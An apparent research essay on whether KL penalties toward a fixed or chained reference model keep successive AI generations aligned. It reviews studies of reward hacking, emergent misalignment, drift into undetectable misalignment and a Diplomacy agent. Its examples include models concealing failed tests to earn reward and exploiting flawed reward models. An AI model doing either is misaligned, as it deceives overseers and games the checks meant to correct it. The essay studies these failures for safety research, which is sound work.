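The example is pessimistic in that it repeats the same flaw in every generation. If each generation's reward had an independent error that averaged zero, the errors would partly cancel. If each error had a standard deviation of one unit, the accumulated shift after ten generations would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 units under the chained scheme, compared with about 1.2 under the mixed scheme and 1 under the fixed scheme. An upward shift of 3.2 units would raise the rate of a behavior from 1% to 19%. Successive generations at one company will probably share graders, data and ideas about what good work looks like, so I expect their errors to be closer to repeated than independent.

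### Why small steps do not limit the total

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Ten steps of at most 0.12 nats each can therefore add up to a direct divergence of more than 1.2 nats. In the example, the ten steps sum to only 0.49 nats, while the direct divergence is about nine times as large.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that small divergences at each step can still leave a model infinitely divergent from the original. They consider a trusted policy, a base policy that imitates it, and a proposed policy that RL has trained to stay near the base. Suppose the trusted policy never takes some action, while the other two take it 0.5% of the time. The trusted policy diverges from the base by about 0.005 nats, and the proposed policy diverges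 from the base by zero. Yet the proposed policy's divergence from the trusted one is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes.

This example does not carry over to every chain of models. It measures the first link as KL(trusted‖base), the forward direction, which imitation keeps small. If every generation used a reverse-KL penalty, the penalty for the first step would be infinite, which would rule that step out. The example does apply to a lineage that mixes methods, such as one where developers first distill a new architecture from its predecessor's text and then run RL against the result. The distillation step can introduce a small probability of something new while barely raising the measured KL, and the RL step can then amplify that probability. Cohen and colleagues also prove a more worrying theorem about imitators in unfamiliar situations, which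 applies even to a single fixed reference.

A chain that uses reverse KL throughout avoids the infinity but not the underlying problem. For small moves, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so a step half as long adds only a quarter as much divergence. Splitting the same change into more steps therefore lowers the measured total. With a hard cap on divergence, or KL budget, of 0.01 nats per generation, a reward that always pushes the same way could still take a behavior from 1% to 99% in about 20 generations, for a total of about 0.2 nats. With a cap of 0.0001 nats, it would take about 200 generations and total only 0.02 nats. The divergence measured directly between the first and last models is 4.5 nats in both cases. Tighter caps slow the drift and shrink the running total, but the model still ends up in the same place.

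Replacing the reference also hides accumulated drift, because divergence from the new reference starts at zero. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* treats this reset as an advantage, since it frees the model from a distant starting point. A developer who prefers to train against recent references could still record each generation's divergence from the original, which takes much less compute than training against it. In the example, this record would have shown 2.09 nats at generation five, even though every individual step looked harmless.

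### Why a moving reference can improve the true reward

Movement toward the reward can be useful, although the mathematical discussion so far has presented it as the danger. Developers train models because they want them to change, and a moving reference sometimes improves what they care about.

The clearest evidence comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to summarize Reddit posts. To tell real improvement from reward hacking, they treated a strong existing reward model with 8 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of summaries, trained a separate reward model on those labels, and used only that imperfect copy for RL. They then scored the resulting summaries with the gold model. In one condition the KL penalty kept its original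 reference throughout, and in the other they replaced the reference with the current model, by default every 200 steps.

| Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The percentages measure how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary. Resets helped a great deal in three cases and made no real difference in the fourth. With resets, the smallest Pythia model beat a model almost three times its size that was trained without them.

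The β/n rule cannot explain this. Ackermann and colleagues tested the rule by comparing a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should match after five rounds if the rule holds. The two runs scored roughly the same on the imperfect reward model, but the run with resets had clearly higher gold scores. Lowering β on the matching schedule while keeping the original reference did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

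Their explanation is based on how training proceeds within a round. At first the reward climbs quickly and the gradients, which determine how the algorithm changes the model, are large. Once the reward levels off, the gradients shrink, and the model settles into a region where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the score. In their measurements, the reward model was also more accurate on outputs from such regions. A plausible reason is that an exploit often depends on a narrow quirk of the reward model, so small parameter changes would sharply reduce its reward. Resetting the reference then encourages the model to stay near the good region it found in the last round, whereas lowering β against the old reference gives it more freedom without keeping it there.

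The formula gives the endpoint of a chain if every round reaches its optimum. These runs stopped well before that point, and two models with the same proxy reward can differ a lot in true quality. These results count against treating all movement from the original as harm. The model had to change to improve from 17.8% to 78.1%, and a scheme that judged safety only by distance from the original would have recorded that improvement as drift.

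Still, the result is less general than the table suggests. When Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, resets won 17.4% of comparisons against 16.9% for a fixed reference at 0.5 billion parameters. At 3 billion, they lost by 49.2% to 52.8%. The team repeated the whole pipeline three times at 1.5 billion, and resets beat the fixed reference only once, in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. We should expect this pattern if resets let a model follow its reward further, which helps when the reward model is accurate, while a fixed anchor limits the damage when it isn't.

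### Other experiments with moving references

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested a moving reference in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, but still compares the model with a reference model. The paper's trust-region version either blends the current model's weights into the reference at every step or replaces the reference with the current model at fixed intervals.

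Their reasoning starts from a known problem with DPO, which should raise the probability of preferred answers but often lowers the probability of preferred and rejected answers alike. The lost probability goes to text unlike anything in the training data. They suspect that once this begins, the training signal becomes too flat to reverse it, and that a new reference restores the signal. In a toy problem, updating the reference moved probability away from the unfamiliar sequences.

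Periodic copying raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 18.2% to 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following. A GPT-4 judge also scored a 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers to 150 provocative prompts for harmlessness, helpfulness and other qualities. At equal divergence from the starting model, the moving-reference versions scored higher than ordinary DPO, and they kept their quality at divergences where ordinary DPO had begun to deteriorate. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that moving away from the starting model is "not inherently bad."

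This result is tentative, because GPT-4 did the judging and the moving reference lost in some of the team's own comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues also found almost no benefit from trust-region DPO on summarization when the gold model was the judge. With Pythia 1B, trust-region DPO scored 45.5% and ordinary DPO scored 45.9%. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the scores were 73.4% and 71.6%.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) comes closer to a succession of generations because it repeats the cycle of collecting preferences, training a reward model and running RL. It varies the model each round starts from, not the reference model, but the same question about inheritance applies. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model, while pooling the preference data from all rounds, was the most robust option. Starting from the previous round's model did worse. Once that model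 had over-optimized against a flawed reward in the second round, later rounds could not repair it, even though the models that restarted kept improving. The drawback of repeated restarts is that they limit how far the model can be optimized.

I think this result is compatible with the summarization result, though the two seem to conflict, because a chain keeps whatever the last round produced. In the runs with resets, each round had a fairly strong penalty and enough steps to reach a good result, so that result was worth keeping. In the iterated runs, the damage from a round that went wrong carried over to the next.

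A fixed reference can also fail because training gets stuck. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a problem in which the base model gives a best answer at least one time in six. A basic RL algorithm with a fixed reference drives the probability of that answer almost to zero while its average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty weak enough to let the model become nearly optimal is too weak to prevent this drop. Resetting the reference avoids the problem because the penalty can then be strong at every step. The proof covers one artificial case, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in language models, but it helps explain why developers of reasoning models already use resets to prolong training.

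Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a failure called reference drift, seen in runs on one or a few GPUs. The training reward rises steadily and the divergence from the frozen reference grows without limit, while scores on a held-out test fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. A common remedy is to refresh the reference about every 100 steps. Verma advises this only for algorithms designed around a moving reference, because refreshing changes what the KL term measures. When the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, Verma recommends keeping it fixed and raising β or stopping earlier. This advice comes from one practitioner's experience with small models and concerns abilities more than values, but it agrees with the derivation above that refreshing the reference lowers the measured divergence without bringing the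 model back toward the base.

### Does repeated modification select for misalignment?

In the worked example, a flawed reward caused the chain to drift. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines a stronger claim, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if the tests for alignment are fixed and unreliable, an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment at each one.

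Heat spreads from a warm pot into a cold room because there are many more ways for it to be scattered than concentrated. Similarly, the argument goes, alignment is a specific arrangement of a model's parameters, and haphazard changes will tend to disturb it. Developers can correct only the misalignment they detect, so the undetectable kind becomes more common over time. A fixed test therefore becomes less useful, much as a fixed reward model does when RL optimizes against it for too long.

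The main objection, which Clymer and colleagues raise themselves, is that a misaligned model that passes every test also requires a very specific arrangement, so it is unclear why models would drift toward it rather than away from it. In reply, they suggest that many more goals may be compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, because a model with almost any goal could have reason to look aligned. As far as they know, nobody has tested this. They also point out that most misalignment seen so far resembles characters from the pretraining data or behavior that RL rewarded, rather than goals that models arrived at by chance.

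Two toy models explore how fast drift might go. One simulates 10,000 agents, each with its own probability of drifting and its own ease of detection. Selection removes the fast drifters, so the survivors drift more and more slowly, and the aligned share falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if few agents drift slowly at the start, much more misalignment gets through before the rate drops. The other model has four trained parameters, including one that biases the misalignment detector. Every time the detector fires, training makes the model a little more aligned and the detector a little less reliable. Alignment eventually collapses unless weakening the detector also has a drawback, for instance because the model needs the same internal representations for its work.

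Clymer and colleagues ran a small experiment with real models, but the results were unclear. They fine-tuned two models and tested them on dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving themselves, such as a request for arguments about a law that would require an AI off-switch. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model barely drifted, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is probably either wrong or unimportant in practice, though they think it could apply better to more capable systems.

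A reader's reply to Clymer and colleagues argues that if modifications damage what a model learned in fine-tuning, the model will most likely fall back toward its base model's behavior. It would become less coherent and less helpful, but would not gain new goals. As with refusals, resisting this drift would require anchoring to an instruction-trained model rather than to the base model.

The detector in the second toy model degrades because training changes the network it is part of. A frozen reference model is separate, so training the successor cannot change it. A chained reference can drift, because a generation that has drifted undetected becomes the reference for the next. But even a frozen reference is a fixed and imperfect test of the kind the hypothesis requires. Selection against it would leave the kinds of misalignment to which the original model already assigned fairly high probability,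 because those add the fewest nats to the penalty.

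## What has a fixed anchor achieved where it has been tried?

No one has anchored successive language models to one original model, but in 2022 a team at Meta AI did something similar with an agent for the board game Diplomacy. The team trained the agent, called Diplodocus, through self-play, in which copies of an agent play one another and learn from the results. Throughout training, it penalized the agent for diverging from one frozen model of human play. Diplodocus became much stronger and still played like a person, while an agent that started from human play but had no anchor drifted away from it. For language models, the evidence comes from single fine-tuning runs, in which KL penalties prevented harmful side effects but sometimes also prevented useful learning.

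### Why self-play drifts from human play

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at once. Only one player can win, but winning almost always takes cooperation. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they signal through their moves, such as supporting a neighbor's attack. If a game ends without a winner, each player's score is the square of their center count divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The seven scores add up to 100%, so players of equal strength average 14.3%.

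Self-play works without human data in two-player games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It leads toward a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In Diplomacy, seven players depend on one another and can settle into many different conventions, only some of which people use. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. In the full game, a single agent built on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did badly against six copies of such an agent.

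DORA's reward was the score of the game, and nothing was wrong with it. But DORA learned to play well with copies of itself, which play differently from people.

### How the anchor works in Diplodocus

Diplodocus builds on an algorithm called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Each player in piKL chooses a policy π for the current turn that maximizes

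u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

where u is the expected score and τ is the anchor policy, a network that imitates human players. The number λ does the job that β does in language model training. The algorithm simulates the turn many times. On each iteration every player samples a move, checks how well each alternative would have done against the moves the others sampled, and updates its probabilities to

π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ·ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) )

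Q(a) is the average score that move a would have earned so far, and κ is a temperature that shrinks over the iterations. As κ approaches zero, the expression becomes τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the solution for a KL-penalized language model, with human play in place of the original base model.

Jacob and colleagues also tested anchored search in chess and Go, where a standard search guided by a human-imitating network behaves like a KL penalty toward that network. A network trained on chess players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves on its own and 54.3% with search. For professional Go players, search raised the figure from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, search won more than 90% of games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better. When the pull toward the network was weakest, accuracy in chess fell to 52.4%. A moderate anchor therefore produced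 stronger and more human play than imitation alone, probably because people plan ahead and imitation captures planning poorly. The networks were not trained during these tests, so they could not drift.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the penalty part of training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained the anchor on about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of the top half of rated players, and then kept it fixed while the agent trained. The agent's policy network started as a copy of the anchor, and a value network predicted final scores. On every turn of a self-play game, the policy network proposed candidate moves for each player, and the anchored algorithm searched for an equilibrium among them. The policy network then learned to propose the moves that the equilibrium favored, and the value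 network learned to predict the scores it implied.

The team also replaced the single λ with a range of values. On each iteration, every player draws a λ at random, which represents a population in which some people stick to familiar moves and others calculate more. Two versions were trained, Diplodocus-High with values of 0.01 and 0.1 and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1.

If a move raises the expected score by one percentage point, the formula with κ at zero multiplies its odds by 1.1 at λ = 0.1, by 2.7 at λ = 0.01 and by about 10⁴³ at λ = 0.0001. In real games, both versions modeled the other players with varying λ, but after the first turn they chose their own moves at 0.0001, where the penalty barely restrains them. The human anchor shaped Diplodocus mainly through the agent's predictions of the other players and through networks trained on anchored games. Its success is therefore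 weak evidence for keeping an agent's every action close to human behavior.

### Results against machines and people

Bakhtin and colleagues retrained several rival agents with the same network architecture. DNVI started from the same human imitation as Diplodocus but had no anchor afterwards. DNVI-NPU was a compromise that took its candidate moves from the human-imitation network throughout self-play. HedgeBot searched with human-imitation networks and had no self-play training. BRBot learned to exploit opponents who played exactly like the human-imitation network. The table gives the agents' average scores against a varied population of AI agents and, for the four that took part, in a tournament with people.

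| Agent | Starting point | Human influence during self-play | Score against AI agents | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Human imitation | Fixed anchor | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Human imitation | Fixed anchor | 28% | 27% |
| DNVI-NPU | Human imitation | Candidate moves only | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Human imitation | Opponents only | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Human imitation | None | 15% | – |
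| HedgeBot | Human imitation | No self-play | 14% | – |
| DORA | Random | None | 13% | 13% |

Scores against AI agents have a standard error of one point, so DNVI's self-play gained it almost nothing over HedgeBot, a search that used the original human networks. Similar training with the anchor doubled the score.

The team also checked how often each agent's most probable move matched the human player's move in about 630 games held out from training. DNVI and DORA diverged from human play as training went on, while Diplodocus-High continued to predict human moves accurately and improved its score. DNVI's result matters for language models because it had a human starting point, as a successor to a human-trained base model would, but still moved away from human behavior during optimization.

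The anchor also had to be present during training. All the agents in this comparison played with the same search settings, so the difference came from what their networks had learned. In a separate test, anchored search improved human-imitation networks slightly at most when it was added only at playing time, but it greatly improved networks that had trained with the anchor.

The AI population may have favored Diplodocus, because all eight agents in it relied on human-imitation networks in some way and five used the same anchored search as Diplodocus. The tournament with people is a better test in this respect. Sixty-two participants, from beginners to experts, played 200 games, 50 with each of the four AI agents. Each game had six people and one agent, whose identity the people did not know. On a rating that adjusted for opponents and starting positions, Diplodocus-High ranked first among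 the 43 players with at least five games, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA thirty-second.

The standard errors were large, at about four points for each version of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Most importantly for the question of drift, DNVI did not play, so the comparison between an anchored agent and one that drifted from a human start comes only from games between machines.

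Three experts reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak. They agreed more about DORA's weaknesses. One expert thought it misjudged what people were likely to do and failed to allow for players who wanted revenge.

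### What differs from a succession of language models

Diplomacy is a favorable case for an anchor because the reward and the penalty mostly encourage the same behavior. An agent that understands human conventions scores higher when it plays with people. A language model that learns to write software does not earn extra reward for staying near human text. The Diplomacy score is also exactly what the designers wanted, so the experiment does not test whether an anchor stops a model from exploiting a flawed reward.

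Diplodocus was also one training run of one small network. Its anchor had the same architecture as the agent, chose among the same moves and covered a single game that many people already played well. None of this would hold for an old language model anchoring a much more capable successor. The team never tried an anchor that moved with the agent, so the results compare a fixed reference only with no reference, not with a chained one.

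The experiment supports the narrower claim that optimization can move an agent away from the human behavior it started with, even when the reward is correct, and that a constant penalty during training can prevent this.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from a narrow training task to unrelated areas, offers a test of a fixed anchor when the training itself is harmful. In the original example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect under other conditions, including RL on reasoning models. Emergent misalignment is a plausible danger for systems that train their successors, because a narrow flaw in one generation's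 data could change the next generation's behavior far beyond the subject of that data.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. In some runs they added the KL penalty, which penalized divergence from the original model on the training examples. They then asked eight open-ended questions on other subjects, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o mini score the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

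A penalty strength of 0.1 reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 25.3% to 2.2% after training on legal advice, from 19.8% to 1.6% after medical advice, from 26.3% to 2.0% after security advice, and from 4.0% to 0.4% after insecure code. Answers also became more coherent. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate after legal advice fell from 40.8% to 5.8%. The penalty applied only to the narrow training examples and never to the test questions. In these runs, holding the model close to its reference on those examples was enough to protect its behavior elsewhere.

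The effect depended heavily on the penalty's strength, as the runs on medical advice show.

| Penalty strength | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.03 halved misalignment on general questions, while the model still learned to give bad medical advice. At 0.3, the model learned neither the bad advice nor the broader misalignment. No setting completely stopped misalignment from spreading beyond medical advice while still letting the model fully learn that advice. Kaczér and colleagues count failure to learn the bad advice as a drawback because it stands in for whatever a developer's customer wants to teach. A KL penalty penalizes good and bad lessons equally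 if both require the same divergence from the reference model.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages. Nearly all come from single runs, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates of emergent misalignment shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. When Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of their answers with GPT-4o, the ranking of methods stayed the same but the absolute scores could change. The measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

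The choice of reference is a larger problem for the proposal. The reference model here already followed instructions and gave almost no misaligned answers. A raw base model has not been trained to behave this way, so anchoring to one would probably protect less.

### What the penalty cost

Kaczér and colleagues trained models on benign tasks to test whether the penalty also blocks harmless learning. One task was algebra with redefined operators, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Another was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. For a third, they used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a penalty strength of 0.1.

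| Task | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algebra | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Addition and multiplication swapped | 0.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| All four operators redefined | 0.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Faroese questions | 0.0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| GSM8K | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The model started from zero on both tasks. With the penalty, it learned nothing about the redefined operators but learned to answer the Faroese questions slightly better than it did without the penalty. A likely explanation is that the two tasks conflict with the reference to different degrees. A model trained on millions of ordinary sums assigns nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so switching to any other answer produces a large KL divergence. Its predictions about Faroese are less firm, and in this kind of test the answer usually appears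 in the passage. If this is right, an anchor mainly hinders learning that contradicts the original model's confident predictions, and leaves more room for skills that model lacked.

On GSM8K, the loss of accuracy was small at a penalty strength of 0.1 but grew quickly at higher strengths. Accuracy was 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is below the score before any training. The penalty strengths in this table and the previous one are not directly comparable, because supervised fine-tuning and RL weigh the penalty against different quantities. Still, the same strengths that eliminated emergent misalignment in one setting substantially reduced accuracy in the other.

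The best method overall in the study by Kaczér and colleagues mixed a small number of ordinary, harmless examples into the training data instead of using a KL penalty. They chose examples that an aligned model assigned much higher probability to than deliberately misaligned models did, and dropped any that were refusals. With 5% extra data, general misalignment fell to 0.8% after training on legal advice and 1.5% after training on medical advice. The model still learned the narrow task fully, and it learned the redefined operators about as well as it did without a safeguard.

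With the mixing method, about 15% of general answers after legal training were incoherent, compared with 2.3% under the KL penalty. In the 32-billion-parameter model, mixing in 5% extra data left 7.9% misalignment after training on medical advice, and 50% extra data left 0.4%, compared with 2.5% under the KL penalty. The mixing method also needs examples of misaligned models to select the data, so it may work less well against new kinds of misalignment.

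A simpler variant resembles the distillation form of the anchor proposal. The team had the original model answer random harmless requests and mixed the answers into the training data. Adding 5% of this material cut misalignment to 2.5% after training on legal advice and 4.5% after training on medical advice, again without blocking the narrow task. The student learned from its reference only on requests where the developers wanted its behavior to stay the same. A KL penalty on all the training data, by contrast, also pushes the student to stay close to the reference on the task it is supposed to learn. Developers could avoid this conflict by applying the penalty only to data that bears on alignment.

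### Divergence as a measure of forgetting

An anchor is meant to preserve what the original model had, so it matters how well KL divergence tracks what a model loses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by RL with a simple reward for success. The RL runs had no KL penalty, as in much recent training of reasoning models. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense and coding. They ran a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm.

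Models trained with RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss of older skills, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning reached the same level only with considerable forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting under either method was KL(π₀‖π), the forward divergence of the trained model π from its starting model π₀, measured on the new task alone. In the language models, a curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

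The fit was tighter in a small image network that the researchers could train hundreds of times. They first taught it to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways, some much closer to its original behavior than others. The divergence on digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for reverse KL. The R² was at most 0.58 for measures of how far the network's weights had moved and at most 0.55 for measures of its internal activity.

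Two experiments support a causal link between divergence and forgetting. When the team used supervised fine-tuning to train a network on the labels that solve the digit task with the least possible divergence, it forgot even less than a network trained with RL. Supervised training on the output of an RL-trained model also preserved as much as RL itself. So RL seems to preserve old skills because it stays close to its starting model, which it does by reweighting answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can pull a model toward text that it would never have written.

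An anchor is appealing in practice because developers don't have to list every old skill and test it. They could measure the divergence on new tasks to get a fair estimate of how much ability the model has lost on others. They should probably record both forward and reverse KL, since forward KL was the slightly better predictor.

The results do not show that divergence also tracks changes in values. Five of the six benchmarks measure abilities, and the sixth, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why divergence on one task damages skills on another, or whether the relationship holds in frontier models. They also studied only one round of training at a time. RL tends to stay near its starting point, which limits forgetting within a generation, but each generation has a new starting point, so small losses could add up to a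 large one over ten rounds.

### What happens when the penalty stops

A KL penalty can suppress a behavior without removing training's tendency to produce it. Kaczér and colleagues describe a result by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who also used KL penalties to suppress emergent misalignment. After a little further training without the penalty, the model became broadly misaligned again. Soligo and colleagues argue that training finds general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment because it requires a smaller change to the model's parameters and is more stable.

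Other evidence suggests that models can move back and forth. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few aligned examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper concludes that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied, which is also a reason for caution about Soligo and colleagues' finding. Both results come from fine-tuning experiments, not from successive generations.

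Suppose developers anchor nine generations but omit the penalty from the tenth, perhaps because it slows down a commercially important run. In the earlier coding example, where a flawed reward favors concealing a failed test, the anchored models conceal 2.7% of failures at β = 1, while the optimal policy for the tenth model is to conceal all of them. Anchoring the first nine generations doesn't protect the tenth, because the flaw in the reward was never fixed.

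If the eleventh generation restores the anchor, concealment should return to 2.7% under the formula, but actual training may not get there. Suppose the tenth model conceals 99.9% of failures and the eleventh starts from a copy of it. An RL run that samples 64 answers per prompt, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, would produce an honest report on only about 6% of prompts. On the rest, every answer would conceal the failure, so a run that estimates the penalty from whole sampled answers and compares them only with one another could not reinforce honest reporting. Developers would do better to discard the tenth model and start again from the ninth. They would also have to discard any training data and grades the tenth model produced, because restoring the anchor does not correct a reward that an unanchored model has already shaped.

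## Does staying close in KL divergence keep a model's values close?

A KL penalty compares the probabilities that two models assign to text, while designers care about whether a successor reports its failures, accepts correction and avoids disastrous acts. The penalty does limit these behaviors, because a model acts only through its outputs, and the penalty is large when a successor often produces outputs that the original base model almost never produced. But this limit is weaker than it appears, and it reflects what the base model would not do, which can differ from what people would not do.

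### What a small divergence rules out

Suppose the reference model commits some harmful act with probability q and the new model does so with probability p. If we sort all outputs into those that include the act and those that don't, the divergence between the two sorted distributions can't exceed the divergence between the full ones. The new model's KL divergence from the reference is therefore at least

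p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A KL budget thus caps p, whatever the reward and whatever the training algorithm. The table gives the highest p that each budget allows.

| Probability under the reference | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 8.1% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

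With a KL limit of 0.01 nats, an act that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference stays below 0.2%. Other measures of distance can be much worse. Cohen and colleagues consider a cap on total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that an optimizer under this cap makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. Moving one percentage point of probability counts the same toward the cap wherever it goes, so the optimizer moves it to the highest-scoring act, however unlikely that act is under the reference.

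There is also direct evidence that a KL penalty preserves behavior related to values. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or coding, then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, sycophancy, power-seeking and acceptance of correction. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for RL. This matches the earlier finding that RL causes less forgetting of skills.

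The team added a KL penalty when fine-tuning two 3-billion-parameter models. On a finer set of scores, the average shift fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 2.29 at its strongest setting, and the number of scores that had clearly moved fell from 32 to 13 out of 112. About half of the drift remained, and the penalty reversed some improvements along with the harm.

### Rare acts cost little

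In the table, when KL divergence is limited to 1 nat, making an act a thousand times rarer under the reference model lowers its maximum probability under the new model only from 9.5% to 5.9%. The divergence needed to make a rare act common grows with the logarithm of its original rarity, so a reference model that almost never misbehaves offers only slightly more protection than one that seldom does.

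Realistic KL budgets are also large enough to allow very unusual answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates that drawing 60,000 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one corresponds to about 10 nats of KL divergence.

Disasters matter even when they are rare. Raising the probability of a disastrous act from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only 0.013 nats of KL divergence, too little to distinguish from the noise in any normal training run. Yet a system that handled a million requests a day would then commit the act about a thousand times a day.

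*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can exploit a flawed reward while staying close to the reference model in KL divergence. The paper calls a reward heavy-tailed if the probability of extremely high values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. It does so by very rarely producing an output with an enormous reward. If those rewards come from scoring errors, the policy need not be any more useful than the reference.

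The result is different when the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can then raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found none worth exploiting. If a model used the best of these strings in 1% of its answers, KL divergence would rise by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

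This extreme failure is probably not a danger for rewards like those in the study, and it cannot happen with a reward that has an upper limit, such as a pass or fail on a software test. But the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they expect that future rewards could have heavier tails. A reward based on an agent's profit, for example, would have no obvious upper limit.

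### Why an imitator leaves room for inhuman acts

These bounds compare the new model with the base model, but the base model only imitates the people who wrote its training text. Because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, staying close to the base model does not guarantee staying close to those people. Cohen and colleagues add a deeper argument about what a good imitator must do in an unfamiliar situation.

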